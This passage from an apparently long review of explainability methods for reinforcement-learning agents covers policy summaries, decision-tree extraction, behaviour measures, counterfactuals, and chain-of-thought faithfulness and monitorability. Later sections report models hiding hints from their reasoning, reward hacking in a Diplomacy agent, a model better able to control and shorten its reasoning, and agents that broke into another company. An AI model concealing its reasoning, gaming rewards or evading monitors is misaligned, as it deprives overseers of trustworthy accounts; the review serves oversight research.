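A policy summary is a short selection of situations, each shown with the action the agent took. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the situations where the choice of action matters most. Their algorithm runs the agent and scores each situation s by the gap between the best and worst action values:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

*I Don't Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit, where driving on would mean a long detour. This situation scores highly because the choice of action makes a large difference to the return. On an empty stretch of road, most actions lead to similar returns, so the score is low. Because the highest-scoring situations may all be nearly identical, a variant of the summarising algorithm also compares each candidate with the most similar situation already in the summary. People judged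 agents' abilities better with these summaries than with baseline ones, and the variant improved their judgements further.

The score depends on which actions are available, a weakness that Amir and Amir acknowledge according to Gajcin and Dusparic. Some invented action values for the booking assistant show how this can distort a summary:

| Situation | Confirm | Book | Hang up | Score without "hang up" | Score with "hang up" |
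|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful date | 11 | 7 | −10 | 4 | 21 |
| Clear date | 13 | 15 | −10 | 2 | 25 |

If the assistant can only confirm or book, the situation with the doubtful date has the higher importance score. Adding an option to hang up, which is equally bad in both situations, reverses the order because the score then mostly measures how well the call is going. The assistant's behaviour doesn't change, since it would never hang up. A summary of the Alexa game-finding assistant would need to leave out the actions that its mask forbids, because the network's values for them may be meaningless.

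Gajcin and Dusparic also object that summaries are useful for visual tasks but unsuitable for tasks with other types of input, such as personal assistants. Their one sentence on this cites the HIGHLIGHTS paper but reports no test. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018), which proposed this kind of research, opens by mentioning voice-controlled assistants, so the proposal was apparently not meant to exclude them. The scoring rule needs action values rather than images, and a dialogue manager trained as a deep Q-network has action values.

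Displaying the result is harder, because three turns from the middle of a phone call may make no sense without the earlier ones, whereas a few seconds of a video game show the whole situation. Adding the dialogue manager's record of the conversation would help, and a user study could test whether it helps enough. The method is harder to apply to language models, which usually have no action values. Their token probabilities are a poor substitute, because the gap between the most and least probable of 100,000 tokens doesn't show how much the choice matters.

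Two other selection rules would work for an assistant without action values. Gajcin and Dusparic describe work by Sequeira and Gervasio that selects situations the agent meets unusually often or rarely, and situations where it is especially certain or uncertain. None of the rules described so far is designed to find moments when the agent's goal changes or an outside event disrupts its plan, so a summary could easily miss how the assistant handles a caller who changes the date halfway through.

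Showing situations where an old and a new version of the assistant disagree is a better way to compare them than summarising each separately. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method that also tries to separate differences in preference from differences in ability. It keeps a disagreement only if both policies are confident and assign similar values to the situation and to the outcomes they reach after a set number of further steps. If the new version skips the read-back to save time, the disagreement could pass this test. But if it then fails more often, the difference in outcomes should rule the disagreement out, provided the networks' own estimates are accurate.

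### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A summary shows examples and leaves people to work out the rule behind them. Another approach is to train a readable model to imitate the network. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), produces a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the observation that ends in an action. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes the procedure, which repeats these steps:

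1. Run the current tree for several episodes and record the situations it reaches. The first round uses the network itself.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would take there.
3. Add the labelled situations to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a sample from this collection, giving more weight to situations where a mistake could be costly.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. The first three steps come from an older algorithm called DAGGER. They are necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and these lead to situations the network would never reach. A tree trained only on episodes the network played would have no examples of how to recover.

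The weight in the fourth step is

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

or how much the return would fall if the tree took the worst action. In the table above, a version of the assistant that always takes the best action has V = 11 for the doubtful date and V = 15 for the clear one. Without the option to hang up, the weights are 4 and 2, so VIPER samples the doubtful date twice as often if both occur equally often in the collection. For such a policy, the weight is identical to the HIGHLIGHTS score, and an irrelevant bad action distorts it in the same way. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are significantly smaller than DAGGER's, though not the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

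When a network outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of the action's value. The weight then reflects how strongly the policy prefers an action, which isn't necessarily related to how much is at stake. The booking assistant from the first section, for example, books with probability 0.9 on a clear date and 0.2 on a doubtful one. The gap between the logarithms for its two actions is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, for the clear date and log(0.8/0.2), or 1.4, for the doubtful one. The clear date therefore gets the larger weight, although a mistake about the doubtful date would probably be more serious.

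A tree that outputs one action also loses the assistant's randomness. The best such tree for this policy is "if there is a date and the recogniser is confident, book; otherwise, ask". If the four possible inputs are equally common, this tree matches the assistant's action 92.5% of the time (the average of 0.9, 0.8, 1 and 1). But it never books on a doubtful date, so it can't help explain why the assistant sometimes does. A tree that gives a probability for each action would preserve this behaviour.

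Other policies may not fit into a small tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly when a tree approximates the network badly. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a related type of tree trained on a Mario game, where deeper trees earned more reward but were harder to follow. Fitting a small tree is a serious problem for assistants that read text, since the tree would need simple tests to apply to sentences.

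### Agreement in unfamiliar situations

High agreement with the network applies only to the kinds of situation the comparison covers. Milani and colleagues warn that a policy learned by imitation depends on the situations in its examples and may fail in new ones.

Suppose that in every recorded call, the caller gives the date at the third turn. The tests "has the caller given a date?" and "is this the third turn or later?" then divide the recorded situations in the same way, so the fitting algorithm could choose either. A tree that uses the turn number can match the network's actions on every recorded call. But if a new caller reaches the fourth turn without giving a date, the network asks for one, while the tree tries to make a booking.

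More recordings of the same kind wouldn't expose the difference between the two rules. VIPER's repeated rounds would help only if the tree's own mistakes led to a call where the rules disagree, which can't happen if the simulated callers always give the date on time. Engineers could instead construct such calls themselves. They would first have to suspect the turn number, but the tree helps with this because anyone can read which tests it uses.

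### Simple formulas for different regions

Some policies are simple in most situations and complicated in a few. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the possible situations into regions and fits a separate linear formula to the policy's actions in each. Each region has a central point, and a situation belongs to the region whose central point is nearest.

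The method starts with a single region and fits a formula for it. It then uses the original policy's critic to find situations where the formula's actions have low values. It groups these situations into clusters, makes new regions around the clusters and repeats the process. The table shows average results over 20 runs on four simulated control tasks.

| Task | Return of the network | Return of the formulas | Number of formulas |
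|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a plane | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| Walking on two legs | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

The car shows how informative a formula can be. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill on the right directly, so it has to back up the opposite slope and gain speed. In one run with three regions, the force in the starting region was

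F = −1.846·x − 1.567 + 39.945·v

where x is the position and v is the speed, with positive values to the right. At x = −0.6, a stationary car gets a force of −0.46, which pushes it left. When it returns to the same place moving right at 0.02, the force is +0.34. A single formula therefore accounts for both reversing and accelerating.

The 56 formulas for a spacecraft are much harder to read, and the walking robot lost more than a quarter of its return even with 117 formulas. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight. The results are also based on returns, and a substitute policy can earn a similar return while acting differently.

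Using the critic reduced the number of formulas. When the researchers placed new regions at random instead, the spacecraft needed 152 formulas for a similar return. However, a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the formula produced a bad action. A call from someone who wants a table at a fully booked restaurant has a low expected return whatever the assistant does. VIPER's weight avoids this problem by comparing different actions in the same situation.

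### Dialogue models with readable actions

Designers can also build a readable step into the model from the start. *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision* (Hudeček and Dušek, 2022) presents a dialogue model that chooses a code before it writes each reply. The code consists of a few variables with 20 possible values each. The model learns to use these values, which nobody defines in advance, while it learns to reproduce recorded conversations. Hudeček and Dušek then use a decision tree to relate the values to familiar dialogue acts, such as offering a restaurant.

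The training data covered restaurant bookings, tourist information and an in-car assistant. Training needed labels only for database queries, which occurred in 24% of turns on average, and a company could take these labels from its call-centre logs. Hudeček and Dušek report that the codes explain most of the model's replies. They did not use reinforcement learning, so their work shows how an assistant could have readable actions rather than how to explain an existing policy. They mention an earlier model by Wen and colleagues that combined such variables with reinforcement learning.

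One of their examples also shows how much a readable action can leave out. A user asks for a moderately priced Italian restaurant, and the database returns Pizza Express, but the model recommends Pizza Hut. It chose the right kind of action, an offer, but filled in the wrong name. The code could at best account for the offer, while the mistake arose when the model put the offer into words. In one version of the model, the part that writes the reply also has direct access to the user's sentence, so the reply may depend on information that isn't in the code.

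### Measuring one habit

Trees and formulas try to describe the whole policy. Rachum and colleagues instead suggest choosing one habit and expressing it as a number. They define a behaviour measure as any function m that takes a policy and returns a number, with a higher number for a stronger habit. Most of their examples are averages over a fixed set of observations, D. For booking on doubtful dates, this would be

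m(π) = average of π(book | o) over all o in D

where every observation in D has a date but low recogniser confidence. The booking assistant books with probability 0.2 in each of them, so m = 0.2.

A measure can also express a comparison. The probability of booking with high confidence minus the probability with low confidence is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Asking why confidence makes such a difference then means asking why this number is high.

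A measure on fixed observations differs from how often the behaviour occurs in use. The section on attribution compared two sets of situations for the booking assistant. If the four inputs are equally common, 25% of situations involve a doubtful date, and the assistant books on a doubtful date in 5% of all situations. If callers who give a date also tend to speak clearly, these figures fall to 10% and 2%. The measure is 0.2 in both cases because the policy is the same.

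The chance that the assistant will book on a doubtful date also rises with the number of turns the date stays doubtful. At 20% per turn, it reaches 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, after three turns. Someone estimating how many customers will get a wrong booking needs these frequencies. The fixed measure is more useful to an engineer comparing two versions of the assistant, because it changes only if the policy does.

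Because the observations are fixed, the engineer can calculate m without running any conversations, and can compute how a small change to each of the network's weights would affect it. Choosing the observations is difficult. Rachum and colleagues point out that a policy may act arbitrarily in situations it never reaches, so a measure could reflect a habit that never appears in practice. A measure can also be too narrow. Their example for flattery in language models is the probability of the phrase "You're right to push back", but a model that gave in to users in different words could still score low.

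They propose adapting three existing methods to explain why a measure is high, but implement none of them:

- *Data attribution* would estimate which training records strengthened or weakened the habit in one round of training. It would miss indirect effects, such as an update that led the policy to collect different data later.
- *Shapley values* would divide the measure among the features of the observation.
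- *Counterfactual policies* would show the smallest change to the policy that brings the measure to a chosen target.

For the last method, they replace the return in an existing technique called COUNTERPOL with the measure. It would look for the policy π that minimises

|m(π) − m*| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where m* is the target, π₀ is the original policy, D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and k sets the penalty for changing the policy. To lower the booking measure from 0.2 to 0.05, the smallest change would move 0.15 of the probability from booking to asking whenever the date is doubtful. This merely restates the request. A large network might give a more interesting answer, because its situations share weights and the change could affect other behaviour.

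Rachum and colleagues defined and tracked a measure for a simulated car, using six hand-picked observations in which the agent's chosen action led to a crash two steps later. The car first learned to survive by driving slowly in the right-hand lane, but later it drove faster and crashed more often because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the extra crashes. They worked this out from the separate parts of the reward, without using any of the three proposed methods.

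### Asking what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the policy would have acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library with four methods for finding such explanations. Three of them search situations that the agent could reach. One of those three methods rewinds several steps and tries different actions to find what would have had to be different in the past.

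They tested the library on a simulated five-station bike-sharing scheme, where a policy decides how many bikes to move between stations. They chose 100 situations with a large gap between the best and worst actions, as in HIGHLIGHTS. All four methods found an alternative for 99% of these. The three search methods took 35 to 191 seconds on average and produced only possible situations. The fourth method, a generative network, needed many hours of training and then took less than a millisecond, but 18% of its alternatives were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for.

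Rewinding could help explain an assistant's decisions, for example by showing that the assistant would have confirmed a date if it had asked a different question two turns earlier. Because the method varies the agent's actions, it would not directly show what the caller could have said differently. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help users.

### Searching thousands of transcripts

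To define a measure or choose a counterfactual, researchers must already know which behaviour they want to study. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for changes in behaviour that nobody had specified in advance. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large language model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other.

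Like a tool-calling assistant, the agent acts by writing a message followed by any number of tool calls, for example to list the legal moves, write to another player or submit orders. Most of the reward comes from winning territory, but the agent also earns 0.02 for each message it sends during movement phases and loses 0.1 for each malformed tool call.

The dataset contains 6,400 trajectories from two training runs. The agent improved in only one of them, and most of the analysis uses 900 trajectories from that run. Each trajectory is about 50,000 tokens long, so this sample contains roughly 45 million tokens, far more than people could read closely. The researchers therefore used two automated methods to generate hypotheses about what had changed.

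One method uses a sparse autoencoder with 262,000 features, trained on a different language model, Gemma 3 27B. The researchers ran the transcripts through Gemma and used the active features as labels for the text. They measured how strongly each feature responded to the agent's own words in each trajectory and correlated this with the training step. A language model then described the features with the strongest correlations, rated how interesting they were and grouped similar ones. For instance, it combined four features related to Napoleon, empire and royal titles into one hypothesis, that the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona. Because the autoencoder receives none of Qwen's activations, these features describe the agent's text but not how the agent decided to write it.

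The other method uses summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened each trajectory to about 10,000 tokens, then combined the shortened versions from each training step into one summary. Claude Opus 4.5 read these summaries and proposed hypotheses, which tended to describe broad changes, such as more hostility towards Germany or fewer tool errors. The feature-based hypotheses described smaller details that the summaries had largely missed, such as issuing ultimatums, switching languages and correcting a mistake mid-thought.

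### Testing the hypotheses

Yan and colleagues first asked three developers of the Diplomacy environment whether each hypothesis was helpful and clear. They then showed three language models two short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked them to identify the later one, both with and without the hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if it improved the models' accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

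| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

The developers rated the summary-based hypotheses highest, but few of these passed the test. This may be partly because each extract had only 250 tokens, which is rarely enough to show a change in long-term strategy.

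The way the researchers selected extracts also makes the test easier for features. For a hypothesis that references to Napoleon increase, they took the late extract from passages where the Napoleon features were active, but chose the early one at random. A model given the hypothesis could pick the extract that mentions Napoleon and be right, even if such references were equally common throughout training. The main test therefore shows that the description matches the text, but not that the behaviour increased. A separate check with two random extracts is more reassuring, because the average improvement was similar, at 7 to 8 percentage points.

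A second study gave the same task to 32 volunteers, using 18 hypotheses. Their accuracy without a hypothesis was about 48%. Seven of the 12 feature-based hypotheses improved on this, but only one of the six from summaries did. Volunteers were right every time when given the hypothesis that the agent increasingly divides the map into "your area" and "my area", and wrong every time when given the hypothesis that it struggles less with the tool for submitting orders.

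These figures are imprecise because 277 responses across 18 hypotheses is at most about 15 each. The paper describes comparing identical pairs of extracts with and without the hypothesis, but every reported improvement is the accuracy minus the same 48%. Some of the differences between hypotheses may therefore come from some extracts being easier than others. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on ratings, because the hypotheses that experts rated most helpful mostly made volunteers less accurate.

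The researchers also tested whether the behaviours were useful by adding ten feature-based hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, which they report as statistically significant (t = 2.91, p = 0.006). That t-value fits 20 games per condition, but the paper describes ten. With ten, and taking the reported spreads as standard deviations, t would be about 2.1 and p slightly above 0.05. The gain may be real, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests, and the experiment can't show which of the ten behaviours helped.

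### An early warning and an unrewarded habit

Two findings are more relevant to a team training an assistant. The successful and unsuccessful runs earned similar rewards until the ninth training step, but a classifier using 20 features could distinguish their trajectories fairly well from the sixth. Most of the difference came from a single feature, which the researchers linked to correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful agent had learned to use this tool. An engineer could act on that straight away. With only two runs, though, it is unclear how often an early difference would predict failure, since any two training runs may diverge in harmless ways.

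Yan and colleagues also found reward hacking in the successful run. The agent began to send duplicate messages, which earned it 0.02 each, and to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. They confirmed both behaviours with a simple text search and suggest that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that bring no reward.

The two habits grew together, but the message reward may not have caused both. The agent might have become more repetitive in general. The researchers could test their explanation by retraining the agent without the message reward and measuring the probability of a duplicate diary entry in the same fixed set of game situations. Ideally they would do this over several runs, since a single run might differ by chance. If the diary habit didn't develop, that would be good evidence for their explanation.

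## Using the assistant's own stated reasoning as an explanation

Any language-model assistant can answer a user who asks why it did something, and many also write out their reasoning before they act. The two kinds of text may look alike, but only reasoning written before the action can have influenced it.

### Before the action and after it

Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes before acting its chain of thought. Suppose that a language model now runs the booking assistant. A caller gives a date on a bad line, and the model writes "I may have misheard the date" before asking the caller to confirm it. If o is the conversation so far, c is the chain of thought and a is the action, then

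π(a | o) = Σ_c π(c | o) · π(a | o, c)

where the sum runs over every chain of thought the model might write. The model reads its own reasoning as input when it writes the next token, so the reasoning can change the action. Writing also lets the model do longer calculations. It can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence for each token, and a chain of thought lets it store an intermediate result and continue from there.

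The model's stated reasoning c may have no effect on the action a it takes after observation o. If π(a | o, c) is the same for every c, the model would have been just as likely to take that action after any other reasoning.

When the model explains an action afterwards, the explanation e comes from π(e | o, c, a). The action is already fixed, so the explanation cannot have contributed to it. The explanation may still be accurate, since the same network processes the same conversation and may respond to the same details. But someone who had only read the transcript could also suggest that the assistant checked a date because the line was bad, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the model has access to the causes of its action.

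### Hints, edits and resampling

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. The chain of thought may justify an answer the model had already reached. The model may need the extra tokens for its computation, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that a reader would miss.

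A hint test checks whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Researchers ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Other tests alter the reasoning. Researchers can cut it off early and make the model act, which shows whether the later sentences affected the action. They can also insert a mistake, for example by changing "Friday" to "Saturday", and check which day the assistant books. To test whether the exact wording matters, they can paraphrase the reasoning and see if the model does worse.

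*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations are faithful by having the model edit them. The model changes its explanation as little as possible to support a different answer. In a new session, it answers the same question with the edited explanation as supporting text. If it gives the different answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. This test is lenient, because a model that follows any text in its prompt would pass even if its original explanation was made up.

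Resampling keeps the text natural. Researchers keep the chain of thought up to a chosen sentence, let the model write the rest many times, and count the resulting actions. This is similar to Shah's method of redrawing an agent's steps, but it works on single sentences. Some invented results for the booking assistant:

| Reasoning kept | Runs in which it asks the caller to confirm |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
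| "The caller wants Friday." | 42% |
| + "The line is bad, so I may have misheard." | 90% |
| + "A wrong booking is worse than another question." | 93% |

The second sentence accounts for most of the difference in the action, but this doesn't show why the model wrote it. The model might write about bad phone lines whenever a caller has a foreign accent. The sentence would then affect the action while hiding the reason for it, and only a test that varied the accent would reveal this.

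*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a related test that changes the factors presented as decisive in the chain of thought and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. If the assistant says it asked for confirmation because the line was bad, but it asks just as often on a clear line, the bad line was not the reason.

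### Models that used a hint without mentioning it

The best-known hint study is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or the answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out merely to be brief.

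The team also studied reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result. Training on difficult mathematics and programming problems at first made the chains of thought more faithful, by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another. The improvement then levelled off, with the model mentioning the hints it used in 28% of cases on the first set and 20% on the second.

A further experiment rewarded answers that matched a hint, even when the hint was wrong. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. No grader had penalised them for mentioning the hints, but they could earn the reward without doing so, so training did not encourage them to mention it.

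This is strong evidence that a chain of thought can leave out the main cause of an answer. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, because copying a hinted answer takes almost no reasoning. Hint tests also become less useful as models improve. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models are less easily swayed by hints, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

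### Predicting what a model will do next

Mayne and colleagues measure instead how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is

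NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so NSG is 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two recorded features. Five models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, with NSG between 11% and 37%. In 5–15% of cases, though, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

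To test whether the explanations contained anything that only the model could know, Mayne and colleagues replaced them with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG with each kind of explanation.

| Model family | Model's own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
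| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from outside models did, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the outside models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit without access to the original model's workings, so most of the benefit came from a sensible interpretation of the case.

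The main experiment randomly varied whether a model explained itself before or after answering, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of explanation. Using chains of thought led to the same overall conclusion. All the main tasks were yes-or-no decisions, so the results may not carry over to an assistant that talks to a user and calls tools.

It's also unclear whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and measured how often the answer did change. That rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The rise can't continue for long, since nine doublings would add more than 100 points. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones.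 Their analysis of successive versions of another model, Olmo 3, suggests that explanations may become more faithful during the training that follows the initial imitation of text.

### Why developers read the reasoning anyway

A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model that reads the transcript. If an agent writes that it will edit the tests to make its code pass, the monitor can flag this even if the reasoning leaves out other things.

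The main argument for relying on written reasoning is that models may need to reason in writing to do difficult tasks. If a model can't complete a long task without working through it in writing, a monitor can see much of that work. Reading the reasoning is also simpler than the methods in earlier sections because it needs no access to the network's weights and no labelled examples. Davies and Bearman give an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running.

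Reading all of an assistant's reasoning adds to computing costs, however. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That figure includes automated reviews of the model's actions and classifiers that check its activations, so reading the reasoning alone should cost less.

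In OpenAI's early results, models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to reduce average monitorability much. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it used more compute. Asking follow-up questions and reading the reasoning behind the replies also helped, so text written after an action can be informative when someone checks it against the facts. But monitorability declined on some tasks that the models could do with little reasoning, where their chains of thought became shorter during training.

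### GPT-6 Astra

That decline worsened with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

The usual tests of an assistant's stated reasoning take three forms. In the first, testers insert a hint and a monitor judges whether it influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor identifies the steps the assistant took to solve a problem that can be solved in only a few ways. In the third, it judges a property of the result, such as whether the assistant cheated. The score depends on both the share of true cases the monitor detects and the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

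Most of the decrease came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal lengths of reasoning, much of the gap closed for longer chains, but it remained on two tests. One of these tests added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical justification. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so on this test they were in one respect more faithful than its chain of thought.

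Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because a model may no longer need to reason in writing on tasks that once required it. The argument still seems to hold for harder tasks, since OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

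Models' ability to control the form of their reasoning has also changed. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models were poor at this. The instructions in the newer tests included using only lowercase letters and avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily misreport it in normal use, but this ability removes one reason to trust what the model writes.

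OpenAI says its concerns are based largely on tests that instructed Astra to avoid detection, but the ordinary tests, which gave no such instruction, also showed a decrease. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, while those that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

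Comparing developers is difficult because, as Davies and Bearman found, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set of faithfulness tests, and the companies measure monitorability in different ways. Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the model's reasoning remains readable and informative.

### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

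If a grader can see the chain of thought, training may reward reasoning that looks good to the grader. A model could then learn to leave its plan to cheat out of its reasoning and still carry it out. More generally, rewarding a model for satisfying a probe or a reasoning monitor can make that signal less informative. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) observed this with probes and with a language-model judge that read only the final output in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

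OpenAI's policy is therefore not to show graders the reasoning. Its training guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend the same to other developers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI states in Astra's system card that it is "fairly confident" there was no significant direct pressure of this kind.

Developers who intend to keep a model's reasoning hidden from graders can expose it by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that this had reduced monitorability. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

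Hiding the reasoning from graders does not remove indirect pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding a certain style of answer could change how the model reasons in writing. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, even though OpenAI believes that graders put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It has found that the increase correlated with the model's growing ability to act without written reasoning, and is fairly sure that changes to the network's design do not explain it.

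## Testing whether explanations help people and auditors

Suppose a researcher explains the booking assistant's behavior by saying, "It asks again when the line is bad." We can test this explanation in several ways, and it can pass one test and fail another.

| Test | What it measures for the booking assistant |
|---|---|
| People like it | How clear and convincing callers or engineers rate the explanation |
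| It matches the policy | Whether low recogniser confidence really makes booking less likely |
| People can predict the agent | Whether readers can tell if the assistant will book or ask in a new call |
| People can find or fix a fault | Whether engineers find the cause of wrong bookings more often with the explanation than without it |

How well people can predict calls from an explanation doesn't show how accurately it describes the policy. A printout of all the network's weights matches the policy perfectly, but nobody could predict a call from it. The mistaken decision tree in the section on behaviour, which relied on the turn number, would let people predict every recorded call.

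Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings show people's opinions of an explanation but not whether it works. They recommend asking people questions that have a right answer. Predictions of the agent's next action are easy to score, but this test can't be used for explanations that state the action, and it covers only one of the hundreds of actions an agent may take to reach a goal. Asking for the agent's overall goal covers longer stretches of behaviour, but researchers have to train several agents with different rewards. Researchers can also ask what change in the situation would have led to a different action, for example whether the assistant would have booked if the caller had spoken clearly.

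### Guessing an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, and a third for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

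The researchers recruited 100 people online, showed them explanations of these agents, and asked them to pick each agent's goal from the four. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
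| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

A participant who guessed would get at least three of the four questions right about 5% of the time. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three right, compared with nine for the forecast, eight for the description and five for SARFA. SARFA scores parts of the screen by their effect on the chosen action.

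The explanations that covered the future probably did better because a goal becomes clearer over a series of actions. A move to the left may be a step towards a dot or away from a ghost, so even a perfect explanation of that move is consistent with several goals. The forecast mainly helped with one goal. Participants identified the agent trying to lose a life, the only one with negative expected rewards, 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% for the other three. The description of the next action worked well only for the agent trying to survive (46.5%), but participants also chose "survive" more than any other answer, in 144 of 400 cases.

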